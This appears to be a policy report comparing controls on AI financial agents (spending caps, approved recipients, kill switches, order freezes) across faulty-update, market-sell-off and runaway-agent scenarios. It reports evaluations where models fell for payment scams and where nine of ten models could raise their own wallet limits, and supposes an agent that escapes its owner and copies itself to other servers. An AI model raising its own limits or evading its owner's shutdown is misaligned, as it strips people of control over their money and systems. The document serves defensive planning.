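Suppose a faulty update makes a million shopping agents and 50,000 treasury agents send money to the wrong accounts. Each shopping agent has the café's limit of $500 a day, and each treasury agent is due to pay $200,000 that afternoon.

Spending controls act first because they check each payment before the money moves. But caps alone would still let up to $500 million of the shoppers' money go to the wrong accounts in a day. They would not protect the companies, whose caps have to be high enough to let the whole $10 billion through. A list of approved recipients would block nearly all of the misdirected money, unless the wrong accounts were on the list.

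Some direct evidence supports such lists. Ghosh let two Claude models operate a wallet and planted traps in some of their tasks. Both models ignored a fake invoice but tried to send money to a fake service for moving tokens between blockchains. Ghosh's guard blocked that payment, and a fixed list of permitted recipients would have blocked it too. In most of the other cases the models' own caution was enough, but a fault in a model that many agents share could remove that caution from all of them at once.

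A list of approved suppliers doesn't prevent an agent from paying one of them too much or too often. Nine of the 12 models that Chen and colleagues tested fell for a seller's trap at least once, and 79% of the scams that worked were repeat charges or quotes above the list price. Five payments for the same $84 order would total $420 and stay within all the café's limits. Blocking a wrong payment also doesn't make the right one, so the companies would keep their $10 billion, but their staff and suppliers would still be waiting to be paid.

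Withdrawing access comes second, because somebody first has to identify the agents that use the faulty model. Many banks may not be ready for this. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. Freezing many agents at once might also be slow. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which designs institutions for agent economies, includes a way to freeze running agents but acknowledges that nobody has modelled the delay when hundreds or thousands need freezing together.

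A general cut-off could also make mistaken payments harder to reverse, because any recipients who use agents could not send the money back through them. Tightening the limits first may be better. Stablecoin Insider, a trade publication, recommends this for one type of agent wallet, followed by logging the agent out and then checking the accounts.

The other options would probably add little. A separate agent economy would contain the fault only if the agents were paying in its currency, and a trading halt doesn't affect payments. A system-wide limit could help, though, if it covered the right total. For example, a bank could pause agents' payments to new recipients once these reached ten times their usual daily total. Checking each mandate separately would not reveal that pattern.

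### Scenario 2: trading agents sell the same assets

The simulations in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* come closest to a published comparison of controls. The table shows the average of the deepest price falls, in percent, in simulations with 400 agents that behave like a DeepSeek model.

| Control | Fake headline | Steady selling by another trader | Crash that starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
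| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange price band and pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Second source required for headlines | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Loss limit that stops an agent from trading | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic order freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for the language model. It did well in all three cases, whereas requiring a second source helped only against the fake headline.

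However, these agents made a decision once every four minutes, at staggered times, so most of their orders were still to come when the freeze began. If they all sold within a second, it would have nothing left to block. By the simulation's own price formula, 400 agents selling 300 shares each would lower a $100 price by at least

400 × 300 × $0.0004 = $48

before any buyer could respond. A price band would act first in that case, because it refuses trades outside the band from the start. The band is weak against a fall spread over several minutes, which is where the freeze works best. The paper did not test simultaneous sales, so this is an inference. The nearest test had agents decide every minute. Without controls, the crash that started elsewhere deepened to 35.9%, but the freeze and the loss limit together kept it to 9.2%.

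The freeze also seems to avoid trapping agents' owners in a falling market, which is a concern about stopping only agents. In the simulation, when the asset's true value dropped by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept the asset. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. But the simulation includes buyers who keep buying however far the price falls, whereas many buyers left the market during the Flash Crash.

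False alarms are a substantial drawback of the freeze. In an hour without any shock, it triggered on average 0.6 times for agents that behaved like a DeepSeek model and 2.4 times for those that behaved like a Gemini model. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so the Gemini-like agents would be unable to trade for about 24 minutes of every calm hour. A less sensitive trigger reduced this to about 15 minutes and protected almost as well.

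One control can also make another ineffective. When the loss limit sold an agent's shares instead of stopping it from trading, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The order freeze didn't help because these forced sales bypassed it, so a firm that used both controls might overestimate its protection.

The simulation has only one asset, so it can't show what happens when a halt pushes sales into another market. Suppose a group of agents has to raise $300 million by evening and plans to sell $200 million of shares and $100 million of bonds. If share trading stops for the day, they may sell $300 million of bonds instead. If each $100 million sold lowers bond prices by 1%, prices would fall by 3% instead of 1%, and anyone who borrowed against bonds may have to add collateral. A short halt in both markets would avoid most of this.

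Limits on withdrawals could make a sell-off worse. An agent that can move only $2,000 a day out of the bank can't meet a broker's demand for $50,000 of collateral, so the broker sells the owner's assets. Cutting off the agent's access to payments would also stop it from posting collateral, so both controls need an exemption for collateral. A separate agent economy would protect outsiders only if the agents were selling assets that outsiders did not hold, and outsiders do hold ordinary shares.

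### Scenario 3: a self-funding agent that its owner can't stop

Suppose an agent has saved $50,000 in USDC by selling data. It pays $30 a day for its servers, and its owner has lost control of it.

If a provider holds the wallet's signing key, the mandate takes effect first, because the provider stops signing when the mandate expires, even if nobody has noticed a problem. The $500 spending limit would hardly matter, since $30 a day is far below it. Circle lets the owners of its agent wallets set transfer limits and approved recipients, and Stablecoin Insider reports that changing them requires a one-time code from a person. But in the test that BTC-ECHO reported, nine out of ten models could raise these wallets' limits, so the owner can't rely on that safeguard.

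If the agent holds the key, Circle can still freeze the USDC, but not any ether the agent has bought with it. With $45,000 in ether, the agent could pay for its servers for another four years if the price held, but the company that runs the servers could stop it the same day. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes a similar point against projects that call agents with wallets autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking anyone, but people can still shut down the model or the servers it depends on. For this scenario, cutting off the agent's computing therefore seems a better way to stop it than cutting off its money. This would fail if the agent had copied itself to servers whose operators didn't know or didn't care.

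A boundary gate would help if the server company accepted only ordinary money and the agent held only agent currency. But the agent would pass a gate that checked for a verified owner, because its owner still exists. She would need a way to report the agent, as she would a stolen card. Trading halts and limits on bank withdrawals would do almost nothing. None of these measures would undo what the agent bought or broke before someone stopped it, or prevent harm it can do without paying.

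A cap on each payment could make an agent harder to find, because it forces the agent to split large purchases into smaller payments. KPMG warns that thousands of small automated steps strain alarms designed for human behaviour.

### Which combinations add protection?

The three scenarios suggest that two controls are worth combining if they respond to different signs of trouble or limit different kinds of damage. These pairings are also judgements.

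| Combination | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daily spending limit and withdrawal of access | Cover each other's gaps | The limit caps the loss until somebody cuts the agent off |
| Price band and automatic order freeze | Cover each other's gaps | One catches sudden falls, the other falls over several minutes |
| Boundary gate and limits on lending against agent assets | Cover each other's gaps | The gate slows outflows, and the lending limits protect banks |
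| Cap on each payment and human approval above the same amount | Mostly repeat each other | An agent can avoid both by splitting a payment |
| Cap on leaving a sandbox and daily limit on bank withdrawals | Mostly repeat each other | Both slow the exit, and neither reduces losses on the assets |
| Two AI reviewers built on similar models | Mostly repeat each other | The same false headline could fool both |

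*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives a good reason for the first pairing. It describes a kill switch that stops a model when the model's confidence in its own decisions drops too low. This switch would miss a model that is confidently wrong. A ceiling on what the agent may do limits the damage from each wrong action, but not the number of wrong actions. The paper therefore treats neither control as a substitute for the other, but links them so that an agent that breaches a limit over a set period triggers the kill switch and has to wait for a review.

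Overlap between controls can be expensive even when it is only partial. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful payments. If *p* is that share and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If the two checks' misses are uncorrelated, only 1% gets through both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% gets through, so the second check catches less than half of what the first one missed. With perfect correlation, the second check adds nothing. A fixed rule therefore usually adds more to an AI reviewer than a second AI reviewer would.

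*Prediction Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models trade on prediction markets, combines isolation with limits on a small scale. Each agent has an isolated account that starts with $10,000. It can't borrow, receive more money or transfer funds to another account, and it can put at most 15% of the account into one market. As a result, no lender can lose money through the agent, and one bad bet can't end its trading. But a million copies of the agent could still put $1.5 billion into the same market on the same day. The benchmark avoids this problem because its agents' positions are small relative to the markets they trade in, though no rule guarantees this for agents in general.

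Someone would also need to coordinate the combinations. Denton suggests that central banks could hold the emergency powers that affect financial stability, consumer regulators could register agents' wallets, and industry standards could cover the software connections. He also mentions a single new authority as an alternative. If the powers were divided, a central bank might block agents' payments while a market regulator kept trading open. Agents could then still lose money but be unable to send collateral.
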